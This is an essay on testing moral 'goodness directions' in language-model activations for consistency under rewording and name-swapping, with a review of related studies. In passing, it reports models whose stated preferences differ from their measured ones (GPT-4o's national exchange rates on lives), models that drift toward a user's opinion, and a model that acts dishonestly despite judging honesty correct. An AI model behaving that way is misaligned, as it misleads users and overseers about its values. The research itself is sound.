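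Weak supervenience is enough if the texts describe separate but exactly similar cases, such as the two embezzlements, provided that the tester treats both as part of the same world. The test needs it in the ascriptive form, because a direction's scores are judgments, or something like them. The rule for judgments doesn't require moral facts to exist. The test doesn't use the global form, because no text describes a whole world.

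### From the thesis to a test

The most literal test, giving the model the same text twice, is useless because every direction w passes it. The same text always produces essentially the same activations, so even a direction for sentence length or one chosen at random gives essentially the same score both times.

Moore noticed a similar problem with the thesis itself. If everything in the universe were unique, it would be true of any predicate that no two exactly similar things differed in it. He therefore insisted that the claim must cover exact duplicates that don't exist but might have. A tester has to create the missing comparison by writing different texts that report the same facts. If F(x) stands for the facts that a text x reports, the consistency rule is

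F(x) = F(y) ⟹ w·h(x) = w·h(y)

The tester can produce such texts by paraphrasing, translating or reordering, but each method can change the facts the text conveys. A translation into Spanish may have to reveal whether Ana's friend is a man or a woman. Reordering "Ana lost her job and stopped repaying Ben" suggests that she stopped repaying him first, so losing her job may no longer seem to be the reason.

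Exact equality is too much to ask of real activations, so the tester needs to measure how far the scores fall short of it. The size of the gaps alone won't do, because the scores have no natural unit, and a direction that gave every text nearly the same score would have small gaps everywhere. A better measure divides the spread of scores within each equivalence class by the spread between classes:

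R = (spread within classes) / (spread between classes)

The numerator of R is the root-mean-square distance between each text's score and the average score of its class. The denominator is the root-mean-square distance between each class average and the overall average. This assumes that every class has the same number of texts. R is 0 if wording makes no difference, and rescaling w doesn't change it.

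Here are invented scores for the loan under two directions, w and v. The scores for each case are for its plain, formal and slangy versions, in that order.

| Case | Scores under w | Average | Scores under v | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana repaid on Friday | 12, 13, 11 | 12 | 9, 13, 5 | 9 |
| Ana repaid a month late | 6, 8, 7 | 7 | 7, 11, 3 | 7 |
| Ana never repaid | 3, 1, 2 | 2 | 5, 9, 1 | 5 |

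Under w, the spread within classes is 0.82 and the spread between them is 4.08, so R is 0.2. Under v, the spread is 3.27 within classes and 1.63 between them, so R is 2. Random scores for three cases in three wordings would give an R of about 1.7, so v does no better than noise on this measure.

A tester who used only one style would have missed that v's scores mostly measure formality, because v ranks the three cases correctly in plain language, in formal language and in slang. Never repaying scores 9 when described formally, higher than the 5 for repaying on time when described in slang.

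R also depends on which cases the tester chooses. Suppose we add a massacre to the cases, which v scores at −63 on average, and style affects its score as much as before. The spread between classes grows, and R for v falls from 2 to 0.11, although v is no better at judging loans. The cases should therefore differ only as much as those the direction is supposed to tell apart. It also helps to report the largest gap within any class, because an average can hide a single wording that changes the score drastically.

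### What the text leaves out

Supervenience applies to cases whose facts are all specified, but test cases are only a few sentences long. "Ana kept the money," for example, leaves open whether Ben had forgiven the loan and whether Ana was destitute. A reader fills in such details from experience, and a language model trained to predict text probably does something similar.

This can produce a gap between two wordings even if the direction scores every complete case consistently. Suppose that the score of a text x is an average over the complete cases it might describe, weighted by how likely each case is given the wording:

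score(x) = Σ p(c | x) · g(c)

Suppose keeping the money scores 8 if Ana needs it for her child's medicine and 2 if she wants a holiday. The wording "Ana held on to the money" might make the medicine 40% likely, giving a score of 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4. "Ana pocketed the money" might make it 10% likely, giving 2.6. The gap of 1.8 comes entirely from different guesses about the facts. Those guesses may be reasonable, since people tend to choose "pocketed" when they think someone has behaved badly.

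The tester can address this by stating the facts that readers would otherwise guess. If both versions add that Ben still wanted the money and that Ana spent it on a holiday, the gap between their scores should shrink. If it doesn't, guesses about those facts didn't cause it. The tester can also ask the model factual questions about each version and discard pairs that get different answers. This check fits the ascriptive thesis, which concerns cases that the judge believes to be alike, but a model's answers may not reveal everything that influenced its activations.

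No description is complete, so the tester has to decide which facts to state. Supervenience doesn't help with this choice because, as McPherson points out, it would even allow the moral significance of a genocide to depend on the position of an atom on Mars. Leaving the atom out of a test case is already a moral judgment, though an easier one than deciding whether to mention that Ana's family was rich.

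### When two wordings report the same facts

"The guard killed the prisoner" and "the guard murdered the prisoner" can describe the same event, but the second sentence reports more facts, because "murdered" implies that the killing was intentional and unlawful. An accurate goodness direction should score the second sentence lower, so a gap between the two scores doesn't violate supervenience.

A tester can keep such pairs apart by putting two texts in the same equivalence class only if each implies the other. "Murdered" implies "killed", but "killed" doesn't imply "murdered", so they belong to different classes. "Ana lent Ben 200 euros" and "Ben borrowed 200 euros from Ana" imply each other, so they belong to the same class. People can usually agree about such implications without agreeing about ethics, especially if the tester asks them only what happened and doesn't show them the scores.

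The rule works less well for words that contain a verdict, such as "wrongly". If the facts already make it wrong for Ana to keep the money, then "Ana wrongly kept the money" adds no base fact to "Ana kept the money", and by supervenience the case is equally good under both descriptions. But a reader who sees "wrongly" learns what the writer thinks, and may infer that the writer knows something bad about Ana, so it is safer to leave verdicts out of every version.

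That isn't always possible, because many ordinary words, such as "kind", "brave" and "cruel", describe and evaluate at once. Philosophers call these *thick* terms. A tester could try to replace "kind" with a neutral account of what the person did. Roberts discusses a view on which this can't always work, because explaining what makes an act kind would require other evaluative words, such as "considerate" or "thoughtful". If that view is right, removing the evaluation also removes some of the information.

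Roberts and others have used thick terms to question supervenience. McPherson finds this hard to believe, since an act could then be brave in one world and not brave in another that was identical in every base respect. Even if he is right that some set of base facts settles whether an act is brave, that set may be far too long and complicated for the tester to write down.

Small rewordings avoid most of these problems but, like other sound rules, catch fewer errors. Retelling the whole loan from Ben's side is a much harder test, but if the score changes, the tester first has to check whether the retelling added or left out a fact.

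## Evidence from cases retold in different words

Researchers have reworded moral cases by breaking their grammar, translating them, reordering them and rewriting them from scratch. Most of these experiments recorded the model's answers, and few looked at a direction inside the model. The answers can change with the wording even when a direction's score stays the same, so the two kinds of evidence need separate treatment.

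### Good deeds in bad grammar

In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) report the most direct test of a direction. They described each of 17 actions (seven good, seven bad and three neutral) in four versions, from flawless to badly broken English, so that morality and grammar varied independently across the 68 sentences. One group of native English speakers rated the sentences' grammar from −10 to 10, and another group rated their morality on the same scale.

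| Sentence | Grammar | Morality |
|---|---|---|
| I donated my kidney to save a stranger's life. | 8.88 | 9.05 |
| I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes. | −7.00 | 8.66 |
| I sold counterfeit cancer medication to desperate patients. | 8.21 | −8.14 |
| I selling counterfeit cancer medications desperate patients. | −5.44 | −8.38 |

Across all 68 sentences, the two ratings were almost uncorrelated (0.05). People gave the kidney donor credit no matter how badly the donor wrote, so the four versions of each action can be treated as one equivalence class.

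The researchers then used the difference of means to find a moral direction and a grammar direction in each of three open-weight models, using 48 pairs of other sentences per direction. The moral pairs contrasted extreme good with extreme evil, such as smuggling clean water into a war zone versus setting off a nuclear device to cause a tsunami. The grammar pairs were mundane, such as "I go to the store everyday" and "I goes to the store everyday".

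The table gives the results for Qwen2.5 7B at layer 21, where the sentences' scores on the two directions correlated most strongly (0.75). F is the ratio of the variation between groups of sentences to the variation within them, and is about 1 when the grouping makes no difference.

| Direction | Effect of morality (F) | Effect of grammar (F) |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 136.5 | 2.0 |
| Grammar | 84.7 | 18.2 |

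Every effect except the 2.0 is statistically significant. The moral direction therefore passed a supervenience check that a direction for polished writing would have failed. Its scores changed with what the person did, but adding mistakes to the description made no detectable difference.

Finding no detectable difference doesn't show that the scores were equal. The analysis sorted the actions into only three moral groups, so taking credit for a colleague's work was in the same group as planning a massacre. The difference between them counted as noise, which could hide a small effect of grammar. Comparing each action only with its own four versions, as the ratio R does, would be a stricter test.

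Whether the direction passes also depends on the layer. In Qwen, grammar significantly affected the moral score at 14 of the 27 layers in the paper's appendix, including the last seven. The effect there was small, and at the final layer F was 7.9 for grammar and 159.8 for morality. Grammar had a significant effect at 26 of 39 layers in Mistral Small 24B, but at only 3 of 41 in Gemma 2 9B, about as many as expected by chance. A tester should therefore choose the layer before looking at the results.

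Some of these failures may be due to the rewording, because the versions that fail worst sometimes add information. One adds that the attacker of a crowded venue acts "evilly", and another that the thief of an elderly patient's medicine steals "secretly". A sentence with such an addition belongs in a different equivalence class from the original.

### What the grammar direction was measuring

The grammar direction is the more worrying result because it followed morality more closely than grammar. It was found from pairs of sentences such as "I goes to the store everyday", which have no moral content. Qwen's answers also mixed morality with grammar. When asked to rate grammar from −10 to 10, the model gave −3.77 to "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult", which is grammatically correct. A likely explanation is that both directions contain part of the broad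 evaluative direction that Liga and colleagues found.

The pairs used to find a direction don't determine what it measures. Even if moral pairs are perfectly matched for legality, the resulting direction can still partly track legality. A paraphrase check wouldn't reveal this, because stealing medicine is still illegal when the case is reworded.

Cho and colleagues found a stranger case in one of Google's embedding models, which turn a text into a single list of numbers. Here they built the moral direction by subtracting the numbers for phrases such as "unethical" from those for phrases such as "ethical", and built the grammar direction the same way from words like "grammatical". The moral direction's scores correlated at 0.53 with people's moral ratings of the sentences and at 0.33 with their grammar ratings, so wording affected the scores. The grammar direction's scores matched the moral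 ratings better, correlating at 0.59 with them and at −0.09 with the grammar ratings.

A second set of 68 sentences used the same 17 actions but varied the price of an object in the background. For example, the nurse at the kidney donation wears either a $25 Casio or a $7,500 Omega. In all three open-weight models, scores on the moral direction varied only with morality, while scores on the price direction varied with both morality and price. Changing the price changes the facts of the case, so this experiment tests whether an irrelevant fact affects the moral score. The price may not always be irrelevant, though. In one item the narrator steals medicine stored in either a cheap backpack or an alligator-skin briefcase, and a reader may well assume that the thief took the bag too. There is also less evidence than for grammar, because the paper gives usable price results for only one layer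 per model. At Gemma's layer, even morality had only a weak effect on the moral score (F = 3.5).

The moral direction influenced the models' answers. Removing it from Qwen's middle layers lowered the correlation between the model's moral ratings and people's ratings of 464 other scenarios from 0.92 to 0.68. If wording shifts the score on this direction, it may therefore also shift the model's answers.

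### Translations and noise

Translation is a harder test than bad grammar because it changes every word. *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues, 2022) applied the method of Schramowski and colleagues to machine translations of questions like "Should I lie?" in Arabic, Czech, German and Chinese. In XLM-R, a small multilingual model, plain averages of the activations gave scores unrelated to people's answers in most languages. After the researchers trained the model to represent whole sentences, the scores correlated with people's answers at 0.74 to 0.86. Scores in different languages correlated with each other at 0.78 (Arabic and Czech) to 0.95 (German and English).

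These correlations are encouraging, but a correlation can be perfect even when supervenience fails. In the loan example, formal wording adds 4 points to every case under the invented direction v, yet the plain and formal scores correlate at 1. Correlation would also fail to reveal a direction that scored everything lower in Czech.

It is also unclear how far the languages shared one direction, because Hämmerl and colleagues translated both the sentences used to find the direction and the sentences it scored. Separate single-language models agreed with one another almost as well (0.86 to 0.92) as the languages did within XLM-R, so similar training data could explain much of the agreement.

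Hämmerl and colleagues also scored the same film subtitles in two languages. *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) attributes the differences between the scores to literal translations and confusion between words, especially in Czech–English pairs. Hämmerl and colleagues found that the models relied heavily on individual words and often misread negation. This is a serious fault in a moral score, because a model that misses the negation could score "I didn't steal it" as if it described stealing.

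Later translation studies have mostly examined models' answers. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that models' verdicts on parallel cases differed across six languages. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) compared English and Chinese and found that the language a model reasoned in mattered about twice as much as the language of the dilemma. Poor translation is an unlikely cause, because two bilingual readers confirmed that a sample of the translations kept the meaning, and the effects were larger in the set of dilemmas whose translations matched the originals more closely. Someone who lets a model reason before reading its goodness score should therefore keep the language of the reasoning fixed.

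Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, tested moral probes another way, by adding random noise to a model's activations until the probes' accuracy fell below 60%. Further training a small model on fables, Darwin or bare moral statements such as "Stealing is wrong" left the probes' best accuracy almost identical, at 74 or 75%. But the model trained on the moral statements needed the least noise to bring the probes below 60%. Correcting for the size of the activations removed about two-thirds of this difference. Equally accurate probes can therefore differ in how much noise it takes to change their classifications.

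Rewording may push the activations the same way every time, so random noise is a poor substitute for it. The paper describes a paraphrase test but leaves it for future work. It reports a related experiment with pairs such as lying to one's parents "to protect" or "to humiliate" a younger brother. Probes trained on three types of sentence were 84.8% accurate on a fourth type that shared almost none of the contrasting words, compared with 59.8% for a classifier that only counted words. The probes had clearly learned more than vocabulary, but they only had to classify each sentence correctly, whereas supervenience requires equal scores for the same case in different words. The weak correlations that Xu and colleagues found between their probes' predictions on paraphrases are still a reason for caution.

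### Reordered and rewritten dilemmas

Studies of answers cover much stronger models. *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) simulated 48,000 conversations with four models, including GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. In each, a simulated user described one of 200 dilemmas, gave one consideration for an action and one against it, and asked what to do. The researchers varied the order of the considerations and whether they came in one message or two. Another model rated the final advice from −1 (definitely don't do it) to 1 (definitely do it).

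Reversing the order switched the advice between for and against in 13 to 22% of cases, depending on the model. Splitting the considerations between two messages switched it in 10 to 24% of cases. Irrelevant remarks about the weather had no effect. When the user stated an opinion, the Gemini and GPT models moved towards it by 2 to 6.5% of the scale on average, while Claude showed no significant shift.

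The order effect is a less clear failure than it seems. On average, order mattered significantly only when the considerations came in separate messages, and the models then favoured the later one. By then, the model had already replied to the first consideration, so its input also included that reply. Tennant and colleagues note that a user who raises a consideration later may be trying to persuade the model, so the order may hint at what the user wants. Chance may also explain some of the switches, because the researchers ran each model with only one random seed, and these models can answer the same prompt differently even at the least random setting.

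Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested an AI agent in three scenarios. In one, it must decide whether to stop a chemical leak without a manager's approval; in another, whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer; and in the third, whether to explain a data policy when its instructions say to link to it. They rewrote each scenario five times, keeping every number and, in their judgment, every morally relevant feature the same. They also varied the stakes over five levels. They ran every wording 100 times to account for chance and measured how often the agent acted.

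Across the nine models, the largest change in that rate from rewording ranged from 46 percentage points (Mistral Large) to 99 (Claude Sonnet 4.6), and it exceeded 50 points for eight of them. A gap of 99 points means the agent almost always acted under one wording and almost never under another. Chance can't explain this, since a rate based on 100 runs has a standard error of at most 5 points. But each figure is the largest of 15 gaps (three scenarios at five levels), so the typical gap is smaller.

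Libert and colleagues took an older scenario, in which an AI trader is tempted to use inside information, and changed its features one at a time. Renaming the stock, the manager or the AI had weak effects. Changing the company's name or the formatting had moderate effects, and rewording the messages had by far the strongest effect of any single change. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B never used the inside information in 27,000 runs. This may reflect a firm disposition, or the models may have learned to recognise the published scenario. Every rewording kept the scenario's basic structure, so the results don't show which explanation is right.

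### Pairs that were not equivalent

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, reported contradictions in up to 78% of the pairs of answers they compared. For each of four scenarios, they asked three small models three questions in the style of each of three ethical theories, which produced 108 answers. Gemini-based agents and human annotators translated the answers into formal logic and looked for conflicts. The 78% figure comes from one scenario under one theory, where 7 of 9 pairs conflicted. Across all the paper's tables, 19 of 108 pairs conflicted, or about 18%.

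Many of the questions weren't equivalent. In the scenario behind the 78%, a woman with dementia keeps asking for her dead husband, and her child tells her that he is at the grocery store. One version calls the lie a violation of duty and asks, "Is this morally correct?" Another version asks the same question after supposing that the child tells her the truth. Because "this" refers to lying in the first version and to telling the truth in the second, a consistent judge could answer no to the first and yes to the second.

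Nokhiz and colleagues also defined conflict broadly. For example, they counted two answers as conflicting when one based the morality of the choice on motives and consequences and the other based it on weighing honesty against harm, though a person could easily hold both views. The study shows that small models change their emphasis when the question's emphasis changes, which is weak evidence about supervenience.

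A tester can also make the opposite mistake of rewarding a model for missing a real difference. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) changed the meaning of 30 moral scenarios through small edits to their wording, such as cutting off an elder's beard "to shave him" rather than "to shame him". On average, people rated someone who always pays off debts before buying things for themselves at 2.56, and someone who pays them off before buying food for their children at −0.32. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, rated them at 3.70 and 3.81.

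A model that does not respond to a morally important detail, such as hungry children, will still look stable if a tester only rewords the case. A test set therefore also needs pairs of cases that are worded similarly but are very different morally.

### What a gap between two wordings can mean

Suppose a direction gives clearly different scores to two descriptions of Ana's default. If the descriptions really report the same facts, the direction may be tracking a rival feature, or it may be a good direction that the tester is reading with a lot of noise. To tell these apart, the tester can treat the score of a text as a sum:

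score = g + b + e

Here g depends on the case, b on the style of the description and e on the incidental wording of the particular text. If the e terms are independent and have a standard deviation of 2, averaging 16 descriptions in the same style reduces that to 2/√16 = 0.5. Averaging doesn't shrink b, so if formal descriptions of a case still score higher than slangy ones afterwards, the direction is partly measuring style.

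Noise can also come from how the researcher found w. In the study of moral foundations, Reblitz-Richardson fitted each probe's 2,049 parameters to only 64 sentences. Many different directions can separate so few sentences, so a probe can be accurate even if its direction is largely accidental. To check for this, Reblitz-Richardson refitted each probe 200 times on random resamples of the sentence pairs and treated a direction as stable if the refits had an average cosine above 0.8 with the original. A tester can likewise recompute a paraphrase gap after each refit. If the gap often changes sign, it reflects the choice of training sentences more than anything in the model.

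When a model's answers or actions change after a case is reworded, the model may be acting on something other than its moral evaluation. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) gives an example from OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. The model consistently chose the honest entry in a record when asked to judge a situation, but it made a different entry in 20 of 32 runs when placed in the same situation and told to act. If such a model's actions changed with the wording, that would not be evidence against a direction that tracks its judgments.

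None of the studies of reordered and rewritten dilemmas measured a goodness direction, so they can't rule out this explanation. Someone with an open-weight model could measure the direction's score for each wording and compare it with the verdict. If the score stays the same while the verdict flips, something else in the model caused the flip. If the score and verdict change together, the wording has probably affected the evaluation.

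Libert and colleagues raise the more radical possibility that a model may have no moral policy beyond its responses to particular wordings, rather than a policy that the wording partly obscures. If so, there is no underlying judgment to recover, and averaging over wordings would only reflect the mix that the tester chose. A partial test is to average separately over two very different kinds of description, such as police reports and text messages between friends, and see whether the cases come out in the same order. If they don't, there is little reason to treat either average as the model's judgment.

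## Universalizability: what changes when the people are swapped

A direction can give every retelling of Ana's default the same score and still be biased in her favour. Ana keeping Ben's money and Ben keeping Ana's are different cases, so rewording the first doesn't show how the direction scores the second. Universalizability is the thesis that covers pairs of cases in which the people are swapped.

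### A judgment and the principle behind it

R. M. Hare, who brought the word "supervenience" into ethics, also gave universalizability its best-known form. In his view, someone who says that Ana ought to repay Ben must accept a principle that supports the judgment without naming anyone, such as "Borrowers who have the money ought to repay it on the day they promised." If Ben later borrows from Ana on the same terms, the principle applies to him too. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare says that people contradict themselves if they judge two situations differently while admitting that the situations have the same universal properties, meaning properties that can be described without referring to any individual.

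A universal principle need not be general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* treats this distinction as Hare's most important undisputed contribution. "Always give true evidence on oath" is less general than "Always tell the truth" because it covers far fewer acts, but both are universal because neither refers to an individual.

This still lets someone condemn Ana and excuse Ben by describing Ana's default completely, down to the colour of her coat, and adopting the principle that any act fitting the description is wrong. Bennett (1960), in *Moral Argument*, blocked this by requiring that the principle mention only some of the case's non-moral features. He accepted that a principle could still be so detailed that it applied to only one real case.

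Bennett thought that the thesis mattered in arguments even in this weak form. Suppose Carla says that Ana acted wrongly because she broke a promise. A critic describes a man who broke a promise in order to take a child to hospital, and Carla doesn't condemn him. She can exclude his case and every later counterexample by adding features to her principle, so she never has to lose the argument. But each time, she has to say which feature makes the difference. If the only difference left is skin colour, she must either admit that she thinks skin colour matters or withdraw her verdict.

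A principle that mentions skin colour is still universal, because any number of people can have the same skin colour. A consistent racist therefore satisfies universalizability. This fits Hare's description of it in *Freedom and reason* (1963) as a logical thesis from which nothing substantially moral follows.

### Supervenience, impartiality and Kant's universal law

Supervenience allows favouritism if being Ana counts as one of the facts of a case. Universalizability doesn't, and the difference is easy to see in the consistency rule. Let π be a rearrangement of the people in a story, such as exchanging Ana and Ben, and let πF(x) stand for the facts that text x reports after that rearrangement. Then

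F(y) = πF(x) ⟹ w·h(y) = w·h(x)

If π leaves everyone in place, this is the rule for supervenience. Any other π tests something that a check on wording can't.

Impartiality is a looser notion than universalizability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) begins with Bernard Gert's purely formal sense, in which people are impartial towards a group in some respect if their actions don't depend on which members benefit or suffer. A murderer who chooses victims for their resemblance to a celebrity may be impartial in this sense about the victims' religion. Moral impartiality usually requires more, such as equal concern for everyone's interests. Someone who believes that powerful people have rights that ordinary people lack doesn't show equal concern. But their view is universalizable if they would grant those rights to anyone who became powerful and give them up if they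 lost power themselves.

Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, which tests whether a principle could be a universal law, is also more demanding than Hare's thesis. In one of Kant's examples, a man borrows money on a promise that he knows he won't keep. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises, so he can't will that everyone follow his principle and still expect it to get him the money. Hare's thesis requires only that he judge like cases alike, which he does if he thinks that all borrowers may make lying promises, including those who borrow from him. Likewise, a direction that scored every default as highly as every repayment would pass any test that only swapped the people.

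### Mackie's three stages

Hare hoped to reach moral conclusions by combining universalizability with a second claim, that anyone who sincerely judges that an act ought to happen must want it to happen. His main example also concerns debt. Ana owes money to Ben, Ben owes money to Carla (Hare uses letters instead of names), and the law lets creditors imprison their debtors. If Ben judges that he ought to have Ana imprisoned, he accepts a principle by which Carla ought to have him imprisoned. He doesn't want that, so Hare argued that he can't sincerely make the judgment. Hare thought the argument would work even if Ben owed nothing, because the principle also covers what should happen if Ben were in Ana's situation.

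J. L. Mackie, in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), distinguished three stages of universalization, and arguments like Hare's draw on more than one.

- *Ignoring who is who.* Ben can't treat his own debts as special just because they are his. Names and words like "I" carry no moral weight in themselves.
- *Taking the other's place.* Ben asks whether he would still accept the principle if he were the debtor, with the debtor's means and social position but his own tastes and values.
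- *Taking on the other's tastes.* Ben also adopts the debtor's preferences and ideals, and looks for a principle that is acceptable from everyone's point of view.

The only plausibly formal requirement is that a verdict not depend on which person is which. A rich man who thinks all debtors belong in prison, and has never imagined being one, may be callous, but he isn't contradicting himself or misusing moral words. Asking him to imagine being in debt adds a requirement about how he reaches his verdicts, and the outcome depends on what he happens to want. Hare conceded in *Freedom and Reason* that a "fanatic" with a strong enough ideal could accept going to prison.

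Taking on other people's tastes brings in much more moral content. In *Moral Thinking*, Hare argued that to suppose oneself in someone's position is to give that person's preferences as much weight as one's own. From this he derived a form of utilitarianism that aims to satisfy people's preferences as far as possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the argument drew almost as much scepticism as attention, because it is hard to believe that making a moral judgment commits anyone to one particular theory. The argument also leaves open which preferences count. Hare called it unfinished business whether to include, for example, people's wishes about what their neighbours eat or whom they sleep with. A tester who used this stage as a check would have to answer such questions first, and would then be testing for a moral view.

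A tester can swap the names in a story no matter what produces the scores. Asking what the scorer would accept in the debtor's place makes no sense when the scorer is a direction in a model's activations, because a direction has no debts or preferences.

Alasdair MacIntyre argued that moral judgments need not be universalizable, using the case of Jean-Paul Sartre's pupil, who had to choose between staying with his mother and leaving to join the fight against the Nazis. The pupil might conclude "I ought to stay" without thinking that anyone else in his position ought to. MacIntyre considered the reply that the pupil would have had no problem unless he already accepted some universal principles, such as one about duties to parents. Whether or not that reply succeeds, the example is about a person deciding what he himself should do, whereas a goodness direction is used to score descriptions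 of cases. If staying and leaving are equally good, they should get equal scores for any pupil with the same general features.

### Which swaps must leave the score unchanged

Swapping names preserves a case's general features only if those features stay with the roles. Swapping Ana and Ben changes the sex of the person in each role, and sex is a general feature. A judge who held men to a stricter standard could therefore score Ana's and Ben's defaults differently and still satisfy universalizability. Most people would reject that standard, but rejecting it is a moral view, even if an easy one. A stricter test uses two names of the same sex, such as Ana and Eva.

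| Original | Changed version | Must the score stay the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, who is rich, kept the money she owed Eva, who is poor. | Eva, who is rich, kept the money she owed Ana, who is poor. | Yes. Only the names have moved. |
| Ana, who is rich, kept the money she owed Eva, who is poor. | Eva, who is poor, kept the money she owed Ana, who is rich. | No. The borrower is now the poorer of the two. |
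| Ana pulled her own child out of the river before Eva's. | Eva pulled her own child out of the river before Ana's. | Yes. Each mother saved her own child first. |
| Ana pulled her own child out of the river before Eva's. | Ana pulled Eva's child out of the river before her own. | No. The rescuer's relation to the child has changed. |

The last row shows why a tester can't replace "my child" with "a stranger" and expect the same score. Many people believe in *agent-relative* duties, which give different people different aims. Ana's duty is to look after Ana's child, and Eva's is to look after Eva's. Each duty favours a particular child, but every parent has one, so the principle is universal. Pettit (2000) makes this point about non-consequentialists in general, who prescribe the same patterns of behaviour to everyone, including respect for the rights of one's dependants and care for one's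 friendships. Brad Hooker similarly distinguishes treating people impartially from applying a rule impartially. A rule that parents must put their own children first requires partial treatment, but someone can apply it in the same way to every parent.

Not everyone accepts such duties. In 1793 William Godwin imagined a fire in which a rescuer could save either Archbishop Fénelon, whose writings would benefit thousands, or a chambermaid. He thought the rescuer should save the archbishop even if the chambermaid was the rescuer's own wife or mother, and asked what magic there was in the pronoun "my". Critics reply that treating a family member as one stranger among millions is a serious mistake. Universalizability doesn't settle the dispute, because each side would apply its own view to any rescuer, so a tester who requires equal scores for "my mother" and "a chambermaid" is testing for agreement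 with Godwin.

It also matters whether a direction is meant to score acts or outcomes. Consequentialists usually rank outcomes without reference to any particular agent, so for them the drowning of a child is equally bad whoever its parents are. Someone can agree with that ranking and still think a parent who stood by acted worse than a stranger who did the same. Most sentences researchers have used to find moral directions describe what someone did, so the relation between the people may legitimately affect their scores.

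### The permutation test on the loan

The loan story has two roles, borrower and lender. A tester writes the story once with a blank for each role and fills the blanks with Ana and Eva both ways round. Doing this for a good ending and a bad one gives four texts. Here are invented scores for them:

| Borrower | Lender | Borrower repaid on Friday | Borrower kept the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Eva | 12 | 3 |
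| Eva | Ana | 11 | 1 |

Defaulting scores 9 or 10 points below repaying, so the direction responds to what the borrower did. But Eva's default scores 2 points lower than Ana's, which is about a fifth of the difference between repaying and defaulting.

The tester could instead replace Ana with someone new and keep the lender. This is also a valid test, because the thesis covers everyone, but the result is harder to interpret. If the word "Ana" slightly raised the score wherever it appeared, replacing it would lower the score of any story, even one in which Ana was the victim. Exchanging the names keeps both in the text, so this effect largely cancels out. Any remaining gap suggests that the score depends on who plays which part.

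A single gap could still be an accident. With 20 names of the same sex, there are 20 × 19 = 380 ways to fill the two roles. For each pair of names, the tester subtracts one default's score from the other's, then averages these differences for each name over its 19 partners. If each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2, each difference has an error of about 2.8 and each average an error of about 0.65. A borrower whose defaults scored 2 points higher than her partners' on average would stand out. If the individual differences were large but all the averages were near zero, the names would be adding noise without favouring anyone in particular.

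Stories with more people need more versions. If Carla vouches for the borrower, there are six ways to assign three names to three roles, and a fourth person makes it 24. The tester needs all of them, because a direction might score borrowers alike whatever their names but score Ana lower than the others when she vouches. Every reference to a person has to change with the name, including phrases such as "her sister", because missing one can change the story, for example by making the lender repay herself.

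### What a name tells the reader

The main difficulty with this test is that names carry information. To many English speakers, "Edith" suggests an older woman than "Kayla" does, and other names suggest a country, a religion or a social class. A language model is trained on the kinds of text those speakers read, so it has probably learned the same associations. Universalizability allows a judgment to depend on age or wealth, because these are general features. If swapping two names also changes how old the borrower seems, a gap between the scores may reflect the inferred age rather than partiality.

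Names can suggest different reasons for keeping the money, just as "held on to" and "pocketed" did. If the model infers that Edith is more likely than Kayla to have forgotten the debt, Edith's failure to repay will score higher. That inference may be a crude stereotype, and there may be good reasons to object to a model that makes it. But the fault would lie in the inference, so replacing the goodness direction wouldn't correct it.

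One remedy is to use invented names such as "Velka" and "Torina". These reveal little about age or income, though they might lead a model to process the story as fantasy. With invented names, the test could also miss some biases, since a direction that scores people with English names higher than people with Arabic ones could give Velka and Torina the same score.

The tester can keep real names by stating the facts outright, as already suggested for reworded cases. Both versions can say that the borrower is 40, earns an average salary, remembered the debt and decided not to pay it. If a gap remains, either the names matter in themselves or they suggest something the tester hasn't thought to state.

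Nationality is harder because it is a feature of the person as well as a clue to other features. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on Hare gives "Greek" as an example of a general term, alongside "man". On that reading, "save Greeks first" is a universal principle, though a repugnant one. Someone could object that it refers to a particular country, but a partisan could avoid this by describing Greece without naming it. A model that values people differently by nationality is therefore open to a serious moral objection, but it hasn't clearly failed a formal test.

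### Lives and rights

The most striking numbers on nationality come from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They repeatedly showed a model two possible states of the world, in both orders, and asked which it would prefer. From these pairwise choices they estimated a utility for each outcome, a number that is higher the more the model tends to choose it. For each country X they then fitted a curve to the utility of N lives:

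U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X

An exchange rate is the number of lives in one country that has the same utility to a model as one life in another. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, had a rate of roughly ten American lives to one Japanese life. It also ranked lives in the United States below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may answer that it has no such preference when someone asks directly.

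The tenfold rate partly reflects how little the model responds to the number of lives. If two countries have the same slope a, the exchange rate is e raised to the power (b₁ − b₂)/a. If Japan's curve is 2.3 points higher than America's, one Japanese life is worth about ten American lives when the slope is 1, and about a hundred when the slope is 0.5. A model that hardly distinguishes between saving ten people and saving a hundred will therefore produce extreme exchange rates even if its preference between countries is mild.

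Inferred facts about the people may also affect the choices. In each of these comparisons, the model favoured the country with the lower average income, as expected if it gave priority to people who are worse off. This could help explain the preference for Pakistan over the United States, but it doesn't explain a tenfold preference for Japan well, because Japan is rich. Life expectancy can't explain the whole pattern either, because Pakistanis die on average about ten years younger than Americans. To separate these explanations, a tester would have to repeat the choices with the people's age, income and remaining life expectancy stated.

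These exchange rates come from the model's answers, not from a direction in its activations. Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict the utility of a single outcome from the model's activations, and in larger models the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. A probe that accurate would presumably reproduce the model's preferences between countries. But its direction tracks what the model chooses when asked what it would prefer, which may not be what the model represents as good.

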